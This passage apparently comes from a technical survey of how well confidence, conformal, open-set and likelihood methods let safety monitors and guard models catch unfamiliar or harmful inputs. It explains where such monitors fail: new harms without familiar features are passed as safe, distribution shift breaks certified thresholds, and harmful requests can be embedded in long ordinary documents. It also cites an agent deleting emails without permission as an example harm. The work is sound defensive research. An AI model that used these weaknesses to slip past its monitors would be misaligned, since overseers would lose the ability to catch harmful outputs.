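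The 1% limit also applies to all prompts, not just those that pass. If the monitor passes half its traffic, up to 2% of what it passes could be harmful. If only 0.5% of prompts are harmful, the monitor could pass all the harmful ones and still meet the limit. Calibrating only on harmful prompts fixes this, because the limit then applies to the share of harmful prompts that pass.

The method doesn't apply to selective risk, because selective risk can rise as a system becomes more cautious, as in the ten verdicts above. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such losses. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) bounds selective risk directly, along with the overall benefit of running the system. It also guarantees a minimum coverage, because a system that abstains on everything makes no errors.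 On one image-segmentation benchmark, Yu and Liu's method certified 22 percentage points more coverage than a standard bound, and on another it had no advantage.

### Where the guarantee needs familiar inputs

All these guarantees assume that calibration data and future inputs come from the same distribution. Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof needs this assumption to apply the binomial formula, which requires the number of errors among accepted calibration examples to follow a binomial distribution whose rate is the error rate on future accepted inputs. If both sets of inputs are independent draws from a distribution P, and the same selection rule is applied to both, the accepted inputs also share a distribution and the rates are equal. If future inputs come from another distribution Q, the calibration data still measures the error rate under P, and the formula does not account for Q.

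Suppose a guard has a certified risk of 2% on the prompts it answers. If one in ten of those prompts is later of a new kind, on which the guard errs 40% of the time, its selective risk rises to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40%, or 5.8%. The bound is still correct for the old prompts, and the guard's confidence may look the same as before. The operator would need new labels to detect the increase.

A change in the share of prompts that are harmful can be enough to make the thresholds wrong. Suppose half of a guard's calibration prompts were harmful but only 1% of live prompts are, while harmful and harmless prompts each look the same as before. The odds of harm are then 99 times lower for every prompt. A prompt that the guard gives a 50% probability of harm, on the border of blocking, has a true probability of 1%, and under the costs above the monitor should pass it.

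Researchers have extended the theory to some kinds of change. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) drops the assumption that calibration and future data are interchangeable. But Yu and Liu point out that this line of work bounds the average loss over all inputs, not the selective risk. They do not claim that their own certificate holds under shift.

### How far selective classifiers fall short

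Even without a guarantee, a selective classifier might work well under shift if it gave the new errors its lowest confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far a selective classifier falls short of a perfect selector, which answers every input that the classifier gets right before any that it gets wrong. If the classifier's accuracy at full coverage is a, the perfect selector's accuracy at coverage t is 1 when t is at most a, and a/t beyond that. For the ten verdicts, a is 0.7, so a perfect selector would be 87.5% accurate at 80% coverage. The actual accuracy was 75%, a gap of 12.5 points.

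They prove an upper bound on this gap when the test data match the training data, then add a last term for practical imperfections:

gap ≤ label noise + approximation error + ranking error + sampling error + (training error and shift)

Label noise is ambiguity that even the best possible classifier could not resolve. Approximation error comes from a classifier too simple for the task, so these two terms roughly match the ambiguous and the hard cases. Ranking error is the accuracy lost by answering the wrong inputs. If a system answers 80% of inputs, its ranking error is its average chance of being right on the 80% it is most likely to get right, minus its average chance on the 80% it actually answers. Sampling error shrinks as the test set grows.

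The terms differ in what an operator can do about them. A larger model reduces approximation error. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the average gap was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 language model and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Temperature scaling made confidence more accurate without closing the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap because averaging changes how the inputs are ranked.

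Rabanser and Papernot also propose a test for ranking error that an operator could apply to a guard model. They train a small network on a classifier's internal features to predict the classifier's mistakes. If this network predicts them better than the classifier's confidence does, the features contain information about errors that the confidence leaves out. The network barely improved on confidence for photographs of ten kinds of object, but it improved a lot for photographs of a hundred kinds and of different car models. The test needs labelled examples of mistakes, so it can find ranking errors only on the kinds of input that somebody has labelled.

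The shift experiments used artificial data that was sheared, rotated or moved, photographs with fifteen kinds of corruption such as blur, fog and noise, and Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test slides come from a different hospital than the training slides. Shift widened the gap in all three, and stronger shifts widened it more. The paper concludes that the classifiers became confidently wrong, so the inputs they still answered were no longer mainly easy ones.

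Part of the wider gap may have another cause. A classifier that makes more mistakes has more of them to misplace, so its gap grows even if its ranking is as good as before. With 1% errors, even a random order loses at most about 0.01 of area, and with 30% it can lose more than 0.2. Heng and Soh's normalised measure corrects for this. They tested an accurate ImageNet classifier on ordinary photographs and on mixtures of ordinary and shifted ones:

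| Test images | AURC of the softmax | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.033 | 0.26 |
| Mixed with corrupted photographs | 0.064 | 0.22 |
| Mixed with sketches | 0.082 | 0.32 |

Adding corrupted photographs to the mixture nearly doubled the area under the curve, yet the normalised score improved slightly. The mixture makes the task easier in one respect, because a selector scores better by ranking clean images above corrupted ones. Still, the ranking did not collapse, and most of the increase in area came from the extra errors. To keep the old error rate, an operator would have to let the model answer far fewer inputs, and a threshold fixed in advance doesn't make that adjustment.

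### Correct cases against incorrect ones

Heng and Soh ask what the best possible confidence score would be. They start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier is right about an input and that it is wrong. Let p_c(x) be the density of input x among the cases that the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) its density among those that it gets wrong. The best score is the likelihood ratio

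s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

Among all rules that reject the same share of correct verdicts, a threshold on s(x) lets through the fewest wrong ones. Suppose that slang makes up 10% of a guard's correct cases and 60% of its wrong ones, while plain prose makes up 60% of the correct cases and 10% of the wrong ones. The ratio of the correct share to the wrong share is 0.17 for slang and 6 for plain prose. Rejecting slang removes 60% of the errors and 10% of the correct verdicts, and rejecting plain prose does the reverse.

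This agrees with Chow's rule. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a verdict is right equal s(x) times the classifier's overall odds of being right, so ranking by s(x) gives the same order as ranking by the true probability of being right. The maximum softmax probability is therefore already optimal if it equals that probability for every input, but good calibration on average isn't enough to guarantee this.

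What the ratio adds is another way to estimate the order. One of Heng and Soh's scores takes the features of the training examples and compares the distance to nearby examples that the classifier got wrong with the distance to nearby examples that it got right:

score = log(distance to wrong examples / distance to right examples)

They then add this score to the margin, the difference between the two highest logits. With a model that matches images to text, the average AURC across ImageNet and six shifted versions of it was 0.084 for the softmax, 0.057 for the margin alone and 0.050 for the combination. Their methods also did best on images of objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes, where every answer is wrong.

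Most of this improvement comes from the margin. A guard model with two labels can't get that part of it, because its margin and its confidence rank inputs identically. The improvement was also much smaller in the one test on text, which used Amazon reviews. On the shifted reviews, the best combination had an AURC of 0.136, compared with 0.139 for the softmax.

In theory, the ratio handles any shift in the inputs, because the density p_w covers all the classifier's mistakes, including those on unfamiliar inputs. In practice, Heng and Soh estimate the ratio from training examples. An input at a distance of 1 from examples the classifier got right and 2 from examples it got wrong scores 0.69. An input at distances of 100 and 101 scores only 0.01, because the two distances become almost equal far from all the data. A score near zero need not be near the bottom of the ranking.

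The method needs relatively few labels. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the combination matched the margin alone using about one labelled image per class, and it kept most of its advantage with 10% of the labels.

### One rule for mistakes and unfamiliar inputs

An operator could instead run two detectors, one for likely mistakes and one for unfamiliar inputs. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, treat the two tasks as one problem and show that simply reusing a score made for either may be inadequate. Chow's costs make the reason clear. Let u be the probability that an input is unfamiliar, and p the probability that the top label is right if the input is familiar. If a wrong answer and any answer to an unfamiliar input both cost 1, then answering costs on average

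(1 − u)(1 − p) + u

and the system should abstain when this is more than the cost of abstaining, say 0.1.

| Input | p | u | Cost of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident but probably new | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Familiar but doubtful | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| A little of each | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

A confidence threshold would miss the input in the top row, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss the one below it. Using two detectors that each reject inputs with a risk above 0.1 would catch both. But they would accept the last input, because its risks of 0.07 and 0.05 exceed 0.1 only when added.

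For a monitor, answering an unfamiliar prompt isn't always wrong, so the formula also needs h, the share of unfamiliar prompts that are harmful. The probability of harm is (1 − u)q + uh. With the costs from before, the monitor should pass a prompt only if this is below 2.5%. Take a prompt with a 10% chance of being unfamiliar (u) and a 0.1% chance of harm if it is familiar (q). The monitor should pass it if h is below 24% and send it to review otherwise. The value of h would be very different for honest users and attackers, and calibration data contain no information about it.

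The estimate of u is a weak point too. Gogulapati tested a classifier of ten kinds of object, using a score that combined softmax confidence, entropy (how evenly the probability is spread over the labels) and a simple distance measure. All test images were familiar. Adding the distance lowered the score's AUROC for separating errors from correct verdicts from 0.924 to 0.881. With 1,000 labelled images and a target risk of 5%, the classifier could answer 85% of the test images using entropy alone and 81% using the three-part score. With 250 labels, no threshold on the three-part score met the target. This was a single training run with a crude distance, and Heng and Soh's more careful version helped even on ordinary photographs. But the result shows that a detector of unfamiliar inputs can reduce coverage when all the inputs are familiar.

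### Certificates under shift

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested certified abstention on language models that choose among listed options, a task close to what guard models do. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on four tasks, including classifying news by topic and film reviews by sentiment. Then they measured errors in nine changed settings, such as bank customers' requests with 77 possible intents, news with some topics much rarer than before, and questions with an extra, nearly identical option. Three training runs gave 27 tests per model.

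They use a procedure called Learn-then-Test, which tries thresholds from strict to lenient, computes a binomial upper bound on the risk at each, and keeps the last one before the first failure. The target was a risk of 10%, with 90% probability. These are the results with a threshold certified on pooled data from the original tasks and two "proxy" tasks that stand in for future shifts:

| Score | Model | Tests above 10% risk | Average risk | Coverage |
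|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | Qwen3-0.6B | 15 of 27 | 16.0% | 43% |
| Learned score | Qwen3-0.6B | 5 of 27 | 6.4% | 38% |
| Maximum probability | Qwen3-4B | 5 of 27 | 7.7% | 56% |
| Learned score | Qwen3-4B | 3 of 27 | 4.8% | 56% |

The learned score is a small regression that predicts errors from the entropy, the highest probability, the margin and the number of options. If the guarantee still held, about three of the 27 tests would be expected to fail, and the learned score comes close to that. The tests share items, so these counts are only a rough guide. The learned score likely does better partly because it takes the number of options into account, and a probability of 0.6 means something different with 77 options than with two. A guard model always has two labels, so it wouldn't gain from this.

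The averages also don't show that in some settings no threshold could work. On the bank requests and on financial news, the smaller model was wrong 30% to 60% of the time even among the 5% of decisions it was most confident about.

When the score also included an input's distance from familiar inputs, failures over three target levels rose from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one. Distance alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.54 and 0.50. In some settings the models handled unfamiliar inputs easily, and in others they gave confident wrong answers to ordinary-looking questions. Shifts in the overall input stream were easier to detect than individual risky inputs. The researchers compared how often each label was predicted in blocks of 50 inputs with its usual frequency, and detected 95% to 99% of the shifts in how common each class was, but these shifts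 did little harm to accuracy.

The pooled certificates needed about 1,400 labelled examples, 600 of them from the proxy tasks. With a stricter target of 5% and labels from the original tasks only, most runs produced no valid threshold, and the system abstained on every shifted input. With the smaller model, it never exceeded the target, but only because it gave no answers. With a 10% target, the safest rule was to certify one threshold on the original tasks and another on the proxy tasks, then apply the stricter one everywhere. This reduced the failures to 3 and 2 of 27, and for the larger model it cut coverage from 60% to 53%. Saeed and colleagues found this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a new test.

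They state that no guarantee is possible for a shift that the calibration data do not represent. After such a shift, the accepted answers could all be right or all be wrong, and the calibration data would be the same. For a new setting, their system waits for labelled examples and sets aside 160 to certify a new threshold. A threshold that accepts 100 of these meets the 10% target only if it makes five errors or fewer. By the time the examples have been labelled, the setting is no longer unfamiliar, so the approach suits slow changes such as new slang better than an attack that succeeds on its first day.

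In another test, the researchers removed the correct option from the list, so every possible answer was wrong. With the learned score and the pooled threshold, the smaller model abstained on 36% of these questions and the larger one on 17%.

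## Can open-set recognition catch kinds of input that were never labelled?

Open-set recognition aims to build classifiers that can answer "none of these" when an input belongs to no known class. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, distinguish this from classification with a reject option, which assumes that every input belongs to a known class and rejects those with low confidence. Researchers developed and tested nearly all open-set methods on images.

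### Open-space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its first formal definition in 2013. They call the space far from all known data "open space". A classifier accepts some region of the whole space as belonging to a class, and its open-space risk is the share of that region that lies in open space:

open-space risk = accepted volume in open space / total accepted volume

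The best classifier minimises

open-space risk + λ × error on the training data

where λ sets how much training errors count. The definition uses volume because nobody knows where the unknown classes are, so far from the data there is no reason to prefer one label to another.

The two-feature monitor from earlier labels a prompt unsafe wherever 3a > 2b, and all its training prompts lie within a distance of 1 from the average. Inside a circle of radius 10, the "unsafe" region is a half-disc with an area of 157. Only 1.6 of that is near the training data, so the open-space risk is 99%. With a radius of 100, the risk is 99.99%, and it approaches 100% as the circle grows because the region has no far edge. If the monitor instead labelled a prompt unsafe only where 3a > 2b and the distance from the average was at most 1.2, the region would have an area of 2.3 and the risk would be 31%, however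 large the circle.

Scheirer and colleagues present their classifier, the 1-vs-set machine, as a step towards a solution. It adds a second boundary parallel to the first and accepts only inputs that fall in the slab between them. In the example, a slab of width 1 reduces the accepted area from 157 to 20, but 92% of that smaller area is open space. The slab also extends without limit in the direction parallel to the boundaries.

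A classifier with low open-space risk can still accept inputs from an unknown class if they fall inside the accepted region. The result also depends on the space used to measure distance. Later work mostly uses the features or logits of a deep network. If feature collapse gives an unfamiliar input nearly the same features as familiar ones, even a tight boundary in that space will accept it.

### OpenMax

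OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult (2015) introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, replaces the softmax with a version that has an extra class called "unknown". It needs a trained classifier but no retraining. The preparation has two steps:

1. For each class, take the training images that the classifier gets right and average their logits. The result is a typical pattern, in which a shark also scores fairly high on "whale" and low on "baseball".
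2. Measure how far each of these images lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances. Statisticians use this distribution for extreme values, and here it describes how far out a genuine member of the class can be.

For a new image, OpenMax then does the following:

3. Take the ten classes with the highest logits. For each, use the Weibull distribution to convert the image's distance from the class average into a probability that the image is an outlier.
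4. Multiply each of these logits by 1 − r × (outlier probability), where r falls from 0.9 for the top class to 0 for the tenth.
5. Add up everything that step 4 removed, and make the total the logit of "unknown".
6. Apply the softmax to all the classes, including "unknown". Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

A classifier of cats, trucks and aeroplanes might receive a photograph of a dog. With three classes, r is 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Cats have average logits of 10, 2 and 0, and the dog's logits are 6, 3 and 2, so its distance from the cat average is √(4² + 1² + 2²) ≈ 4.6. Suppose the Weibull distribution for cats gives an outlier probability of 1 − exp(−(distance/4)⁴), which is 0.82 here, and the dog is certainly an outlier among trucks.

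| Class | Logit | Softmax | Outlier probability | r | New logit | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 94% | 0.82 | 2/3 | 2.7 | 15% |
| Truck | 3 | 5% | 1.00 | 1/3 | 2.0 | 7% |
| Aeroplane | 2 | 2% | not used | 0 | 2.0 | 7% |
| Unknown | – | – | – | – | 4.3 | 71% |

OpenMax rejects the dog. An ordinary cat with logits of 9, 1 and 0 is only 1.4 from the average, so its outlier probability is 0.02 and OpenMax still gives "cat" a probability above 99.9%.

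The example also shows how OpenMax limits open-space risk. If the dog's logits were ten times larger, the softmax would give "cat" a probability of nearly 1. OpenMax would reduce the cat logit from 60 to 20 and give "unknown" a logit of 50. Bendale and Boult prove that thresholding OpenMax's "unknown" probability limits open-space risk, though only in the space of logits.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 photographs from a thousand known categories, 15,000 from unknown categories and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look like nothing recognisable but which classifiers label confidently. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than the softmax with its best threshold, about 4% of the total. It did especially well on the fooling images, but it usually failed to reject new categories that were close variants of known ones. The method also relies on some assumptions about the unknown,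 since Bendale and Boult chose its settings using a sample of unknown images. Sun and Dong (2023) report in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* that researchers have gradually dropped such extreme-value scores because they are complicated to compute.

### Energy and distance scores

Later scores are simpler. The energy score, which Pikus and colleagues tried on a reward model, comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. For logits z_1 to z_K it is

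E(x) = −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

A familiar input should have low energy. Taking the logarithm of the softmax shows how energy differs from confidence:

log(maximum softmax probability) = (largest logit) + E(x)

The log of the softmax confidence is the sum of the largest logit and the energy. Familiar inputs tend to have a higher largest logit, which raises the sum, and a lower energy, which lowers it. In one case, a photograph of a familiar object and one of a house number had confidences of 1.00 and 0.99 but energies of −11.2 and −7.1.

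A confidence threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted 51% of images from six unfamiliar datasets, on average. An energy threshold, also set to accept 95% of familiar images, accepted 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919 with the energy score, and it fell on two of the six datasets.

The ordinary training loss does not fix the overall level of the logits, just as it does not fix the level of a reward model's scores. Energy depends on this level, but in practice other parts of training keep it fairly stable. For example, in the network that Dietterich and Guyer (2022) studied in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, small initial weights and a penalty on large weights kept the weights for different classes centred around zero.

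The Mahalanobis score measures distance between features and needs no logits. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes the average features μ_k of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and which of them vary together. The score of an input with features h is its distance to the nearest class:

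M(x) = smallest over k of (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

With the matrix, the score measures distance relative to how much the features normally vary. For example, one feature might have a standard deviation of 1 and another, unrelated feature a standard deviation of 0.1. A departure of 2 in the first would add 4 to the score, while a departure of 0.5 in the second would add 25. The full method also combines scores from several layers of the network.

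The Mahalanobis score assumes that every class forms one rounded cloud. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops this assumption. It rescales every feature vector to length 1 and takes the distance to the k-th nearest training example:

N(x) = ‖h/‖h‖ − (k-th nearest rescaled training example)‖

The method works with clusters of any shape, and when k is above 1, a single stray training example does not make nearby inputs count as familiar. However, rescaling the feature vectors discards their magnitude. The vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) get the same score, although the smaller magnitude of the second might be a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

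### Better classifiers make better detectors

The simplest score is the largest logit by itself. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that it is competitive with far more elaborate methods if the classifier is good. They trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and used the rest as unknowns. Across three training methods and the standard benchmarks, accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with the AUROC for detecting unknown ones.

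On a benchmark with 20 known and 180 new classes, the maximum softmax probability had a published AUROC of 0.577, and the best specialised method reached 0.793. Vaze and colleagues raised the softmax result to 0.827 by training the ordinary classifier for longer, on more varied versions of its images and with slightly softened labels. Using the largest logit instead of the softmax raised it only to 0.830. Some of the apparent progress in open-set methods may therefore have come from better training.

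On ImageNet, the correlation across different kinds of network was weaker, at 0.88 for new classes similar to known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within one family of networks it was at least 0.99. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, which shares two authors with the earlier paper, reports an inverse correlation across different methods on large datasets. So accuracy is a good guide for improving a given kind of classifier, but a poorer one for choosing between methods.

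New classes' similarity to the known classes matters more than their number. On ImageNet, switching from dissimilar to similar new classes lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 percentage points, whereas increasing the number of new classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by about 0.6. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to mistake the most similar new classes for known ones with high confidence.

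### Missing features and new features

Vaze and colleagues suggest that accurate classifiers detect new classes well because they are better calibrated. Dietterich and Guyer propose the familiarity hypothesis, which is that logit-based detectors respond mainly to the absence of familiar features and hardly at all to new ones.

A logit is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the cat logit adds 3 each for slit pupils, pointed ears and fur. A cat scores 9 and a floppy-eared dog scores 3, which is low enough for the detector to reject it. The same dog wearing a saddle still scores 3, because the network never learned a feature for saddles. If the dog is sitting next to a cat, the image scores 9 and the detector accepts it.

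In one of the experiments, images of known classes strongly activated about ten features on average, and images of new classes about six. In another, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on eight kinds of object and blurred the objects to find which features depended on them. They compared the image the network scored as most novel with the average for its predicted class. Missing features that normally raise that class's logit had lowered it by 6.2, and the other object-related features together had lowered it by 1.3.

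The hypothesis makes predictions that they could test. If the useful signal is the absence of features that matter for a class, the largest logit should beat the Mahalanobis score, which weighs features by how much they vary and ignores which class they support. These are the AUROCs for detecting new classes:

| Score | Six known and four new classes | ImageNet, dissimilar new classes | ImageNet, similar new classes |
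|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 0.883 | 0.818 | 0.732 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.878 | 0.785 | 0.718 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.597 | 0.635 | 0.515 |

This was a plain Mahalanobis score on one layer, so the full method might have done better. As expected, hiding familiar objects also made them look new. When the researchers blurred the known objects, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54.

The third prediction, which has the most practical value, is that a network that learns more features should detect new classes better, because there are more features that a new input can lack. With ten known and ten new classes, training on the known classes alone gave an AUROC of 0.757. Adding 80 other labelled classes to the training data, and ignoring their logits when scoring, raised it to 0.886. The same effect probably explains part of Vaze and colleagues' result, since a more accurate classifier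 has usually learned more specific features.

### Training on example outliers

Extra data can also serve as examples of what to reject. In outlier exposure, developers train a classifier on its normal task and at the same time on a large collection of other inputs, the outliers, for which it should give every class the same probability. For K classes, the loss is

−log p(correct class, familiar input) − (λ/K) Σ log p(k, outlier)

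With two classes and λ = 1, the outlier term is smallest, at 0.69, when the classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5. It rises to 1.20 if the classifier gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Liu, Owens and colleagues instead trained the classifier using the energy, with a penalty when a familiar image's energy was above a limit m_in or an outlier's was below a higher limit m_out. In their tests, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 8.5% of unfamiliar ones after outlier exposure and 3.3% after energy training. Without training on outliers, the lowest rate was 33%.

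These results assume that future unknowns resemble the outliers used in training. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves this for energy training by deriving the energy that a perfectly trained network would give:

E(x) = m_out − (m_out − m_in) × p(familiar | x)

Here p(familiar | x) is the probability that x came from the familiar data rather than from the supplied outliers. The ideal detector is therefore an ordinary two-class classifier that separates the training data from those outliers. The training objective does not determine the score for an input that resembles neither.

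*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* tested outlier exposure on small and large datasets. On small images of ten kinds of object, it raised the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 0.934 to 0.986. It did much less on larger images, where the score was the largest logit:

| Known classes | New classes | Ordinary training | Outliers: scenes | Outliers: varied photographs |
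|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Similar | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.726 |
| Birds | Dissimilar | 0.883 | 0.792 | 0.752 |
| Birds | Similar | 0.793 | 0.738 | 0.703 |
| Aircraft | Dissimilar | 0.907 | 0.884 | 0.742 |

The paper attributes the success on small images mostly to how closely the outliers used in training resembled the unfamiliar test images in the network's features. The outlier collections used with the larger datasets resembled the test images less, and for birds and aircraft they made detection worse.

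A guard model faces the same difficulty because its developers train it to separate ordinary text from known harms, which is the two-class problem that energy training reduces to. Training it on more varied attacks will help it catch attacks that resemble them.

### Safe and unsafe are not like cat and dog

Open-set methods work best when the members of each known class have features in common. Cats look alike, but a safe prompt can be a recipe, a tax question or a page of code, and harmful prompts vary just as widely. Suppose a feature places safe cooking prompts around −5 and an equal number of safe coding prompts around 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0, where there are almost no safe prompts. If a single Gaussian is fitted to the whole safe class, a new kind of prompt at 0 gets a Mahalanobis score of exactly 0, the most typical value possible, while an ordinary coding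 prompt at 5 gets 0.96. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this mistake, as would fitting a separate Gaussian to each topic.

The familiarity hypothesis points to a worse problem for probes. An image classifier can reject a new animal because the animal lacks the features of every known class. A probe has only one output, which is trained to respond to features of known harms. If a new harm lacks those features, the output is low, which means "safe", whereas an open-set detector would treat their absence as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. A guard model with two labels has a slight advantage, because both of its logits could be low. But if its "safe" logit mostly reflects ordinary language, a new harm in ordinary language will raise it.

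Some harms may also look just like safe text. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, give the example of an AI agent that deletes emails without the user's permission. This is unsafe under rules for agents but may not fit the usual definitions of harmful content or cyberattack. Deleting emails is routine, and a record of it contains nothing unusual. The harm comes from the missing permission, so a detector would need the rule about permission as well as a measure of how unusual the text is.

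Attackers can also exploit the problem of the cat next to the dog by putting a harmful request inside a long, ordinary document, which leaves most of the familiar features in place. For images, Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the separate objects first and scoring each one. Text could similarly be scored passage by passage, but this works only if the harm is contained in one passage. Dietterich and Guyer also predict that existing attack methods could easily hide a new object by raising the logit of some known class.

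Direct evidence on text is mixed. Hendrycks and Gimpel's newsgroup experiment was a true open-set test and produced an AUROC of 0.75, but newsgroup topics are much more like object classes than "safe" and "unsafe" are. In Saeed and colleagues' tests on language models, distance from familiar inputs predicted errors little better than chance.

Mo and colleagues measured how guard models cope with new sources of data. They combined nine moderation datasets into one benchmark of 32,460 items with 15 categories of harm, fine-tuned guards on seven of the datasets, and kept the other two for testing. The results for two of the guards, in per cent, were:

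| Guard | Accuracy, familiar sources | Accuracy, new sources | F1 on unsafe items, familiar sources | F1 on unsafe items, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 89.0 | 81.5 | 91.3 | 36.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.2 | 84.8 | 90.5 | 66.1 |

Accuracy fell much less than F1 because most items from the new sources were safe. The figures for Qwen3Guard imply that at most 24% were unsafe, compared with at least 57% in the familiar test data. F1 falls when a smaller share of items is unsafe, even if the guard's error rates stay the same. A guard that catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones has an F1 of 92% when 60% of items are unsafe, and 78% when 20% are. The smaller share of unsafe items therefore explains some of the drop, but not a fall to 36.9%.

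The test held out sources rather than kinds of harm, and the guards could not reject an input as unfamiliar. A direct open-set test could remove one of the 15 categories of harm from training, then measure how well a score separates that category's prompts from familiar ones, both safe and unsafe.

Mo and colleagues' own system can treat an unknown kind of harm as safe. A router sends each conversation to one or more of five specialised guards, for areas such as cybersecurity and physical harm. If the router selects no guard, or if none of the selected guards finds harm in its area, the system returns "safe". Adding a guard for a new threat is easy because the existing guards don't have to change. But developers first have to discover the threat and label examples of it, and until then the system passes any instance that no existing guard flags. An open-set version would need another outcome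 for conversations that match neither a known harm nor a known kind of safe use.

Open-set recognition is most likely to catch unlabelled kinds of input in a narrow application. A bank's assistant receives a limited range of requests, so its operator could define each kind as a class and send everything else to review. A general-purpose assistant constantly receives new kinds of harmless request. The same rule would send many of them to review and would still pass a new kind of harmful request that looked like one of the known kinds.

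A reward model outputs a score and has no classes, so the counterpart of the largest logit would be the score itself. A threshold on it would reject bad responses as unfamiliar and accept any response with a high score. Training pushes a language model towards responses with high scores, so strange responses with high scores are the ones that most need rejecting. Distances between features can still be computed by treating all the preference data as one class, but Geng and colleagues warn that merging known classes this way loses the information that separates them and performs poorly. The distance would also be large for a good answer on a new topic, even if the reward model scored that answer correctly.

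## Can a generative model tell that an input is unfamiliar?

Scores based on a classifier's logits or features can miss differences that were irrelevant to its labels. A likelihood filter instead uses a generative model, which needs no labels because it learns what the inputs look like. The filter rejects inputs with a low likelihood, which is the probability or density the model assigns them.

### Bishop's proposal

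Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, developed this idea for a neural network that monitored the flow of oil in pipelines. It was hard to show that such networks would stay reliable in routine use, and Bishop saw inputs unlike the training data as an important potential source of errors. The remedy is to fit a density p(x) to the training inputs and apply a threshold λ:

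use the network's output if p(x) > λ, and abstain otherwise

*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) describes one option, which is to choose λ so that the accepted region contains 95% of the probability. The system then abstains on about 5% of familiar inputs.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score here is p(x)/q(x), where q is the density of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody knows q, but if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the input space, q is constant, and ranking by the ratio gives the same order as ranking by p(x). This assumption holds for random noise but not for photographs of a new subject.

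The rule looked sounder than classifier confidence for two reasons. Unlike a softmax, a density must integrate to 1 over all possible inputs, so it can't stay high throughout the unbounded space far from the data, where a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 1. A density also depends on the whole input, including details that a classifier ignores.

A density model needs no examples of what to reject, which matters most when an adversary creates the unfamiliar inputs. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) trained a density model only on normal credit-card transactions, and the model detected fraud with an AUROC of 0.946. A classifier trained on known frauds reached 0.991, but it was tested on the same kinds of fraud it was trained on.

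### How generative models compute a likelihood

An autoregressive model predicts an input one piece at a time, each from the pieces before it, and multiplies the probabilities:

p(x) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_D | x_1, …, x_{D−1})

PixelCNN calculates the likelihood of an image by multiplying the probabilities it gives to the actual values of the pixels. If those probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for three pixels, the likelihood of the three together is 1/64.

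A normalizing flow is a network f that turns an input x into a point z of the same size and can run backwards without losing anything. Training makes the points for familiar inputs follow a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian with density p_z. The likelihood is

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches the space around x. If x is a single number and f doubles it, then x = 0.5 becomes z = 1. The Gaussian density at 1 is 0.24 and the stretching factor is 2, so the density at x is 0.24 × 2 = 0.48.

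A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that proposes short codes z for an input and a decoder that tries to rebuild the input from a code. The exact likelihood would require a sum over every possible code, so a VAE calculates a lower bound instead:

log p(x) ≥ average of log p(x | z) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The average is higher when the model rebuilds the input more accurately. The other term penalizes how far the encoder's codes for this input, q(z | x), depart from the usual distribution of codes, p(z).

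Researchers usually report likelihoods of images in bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

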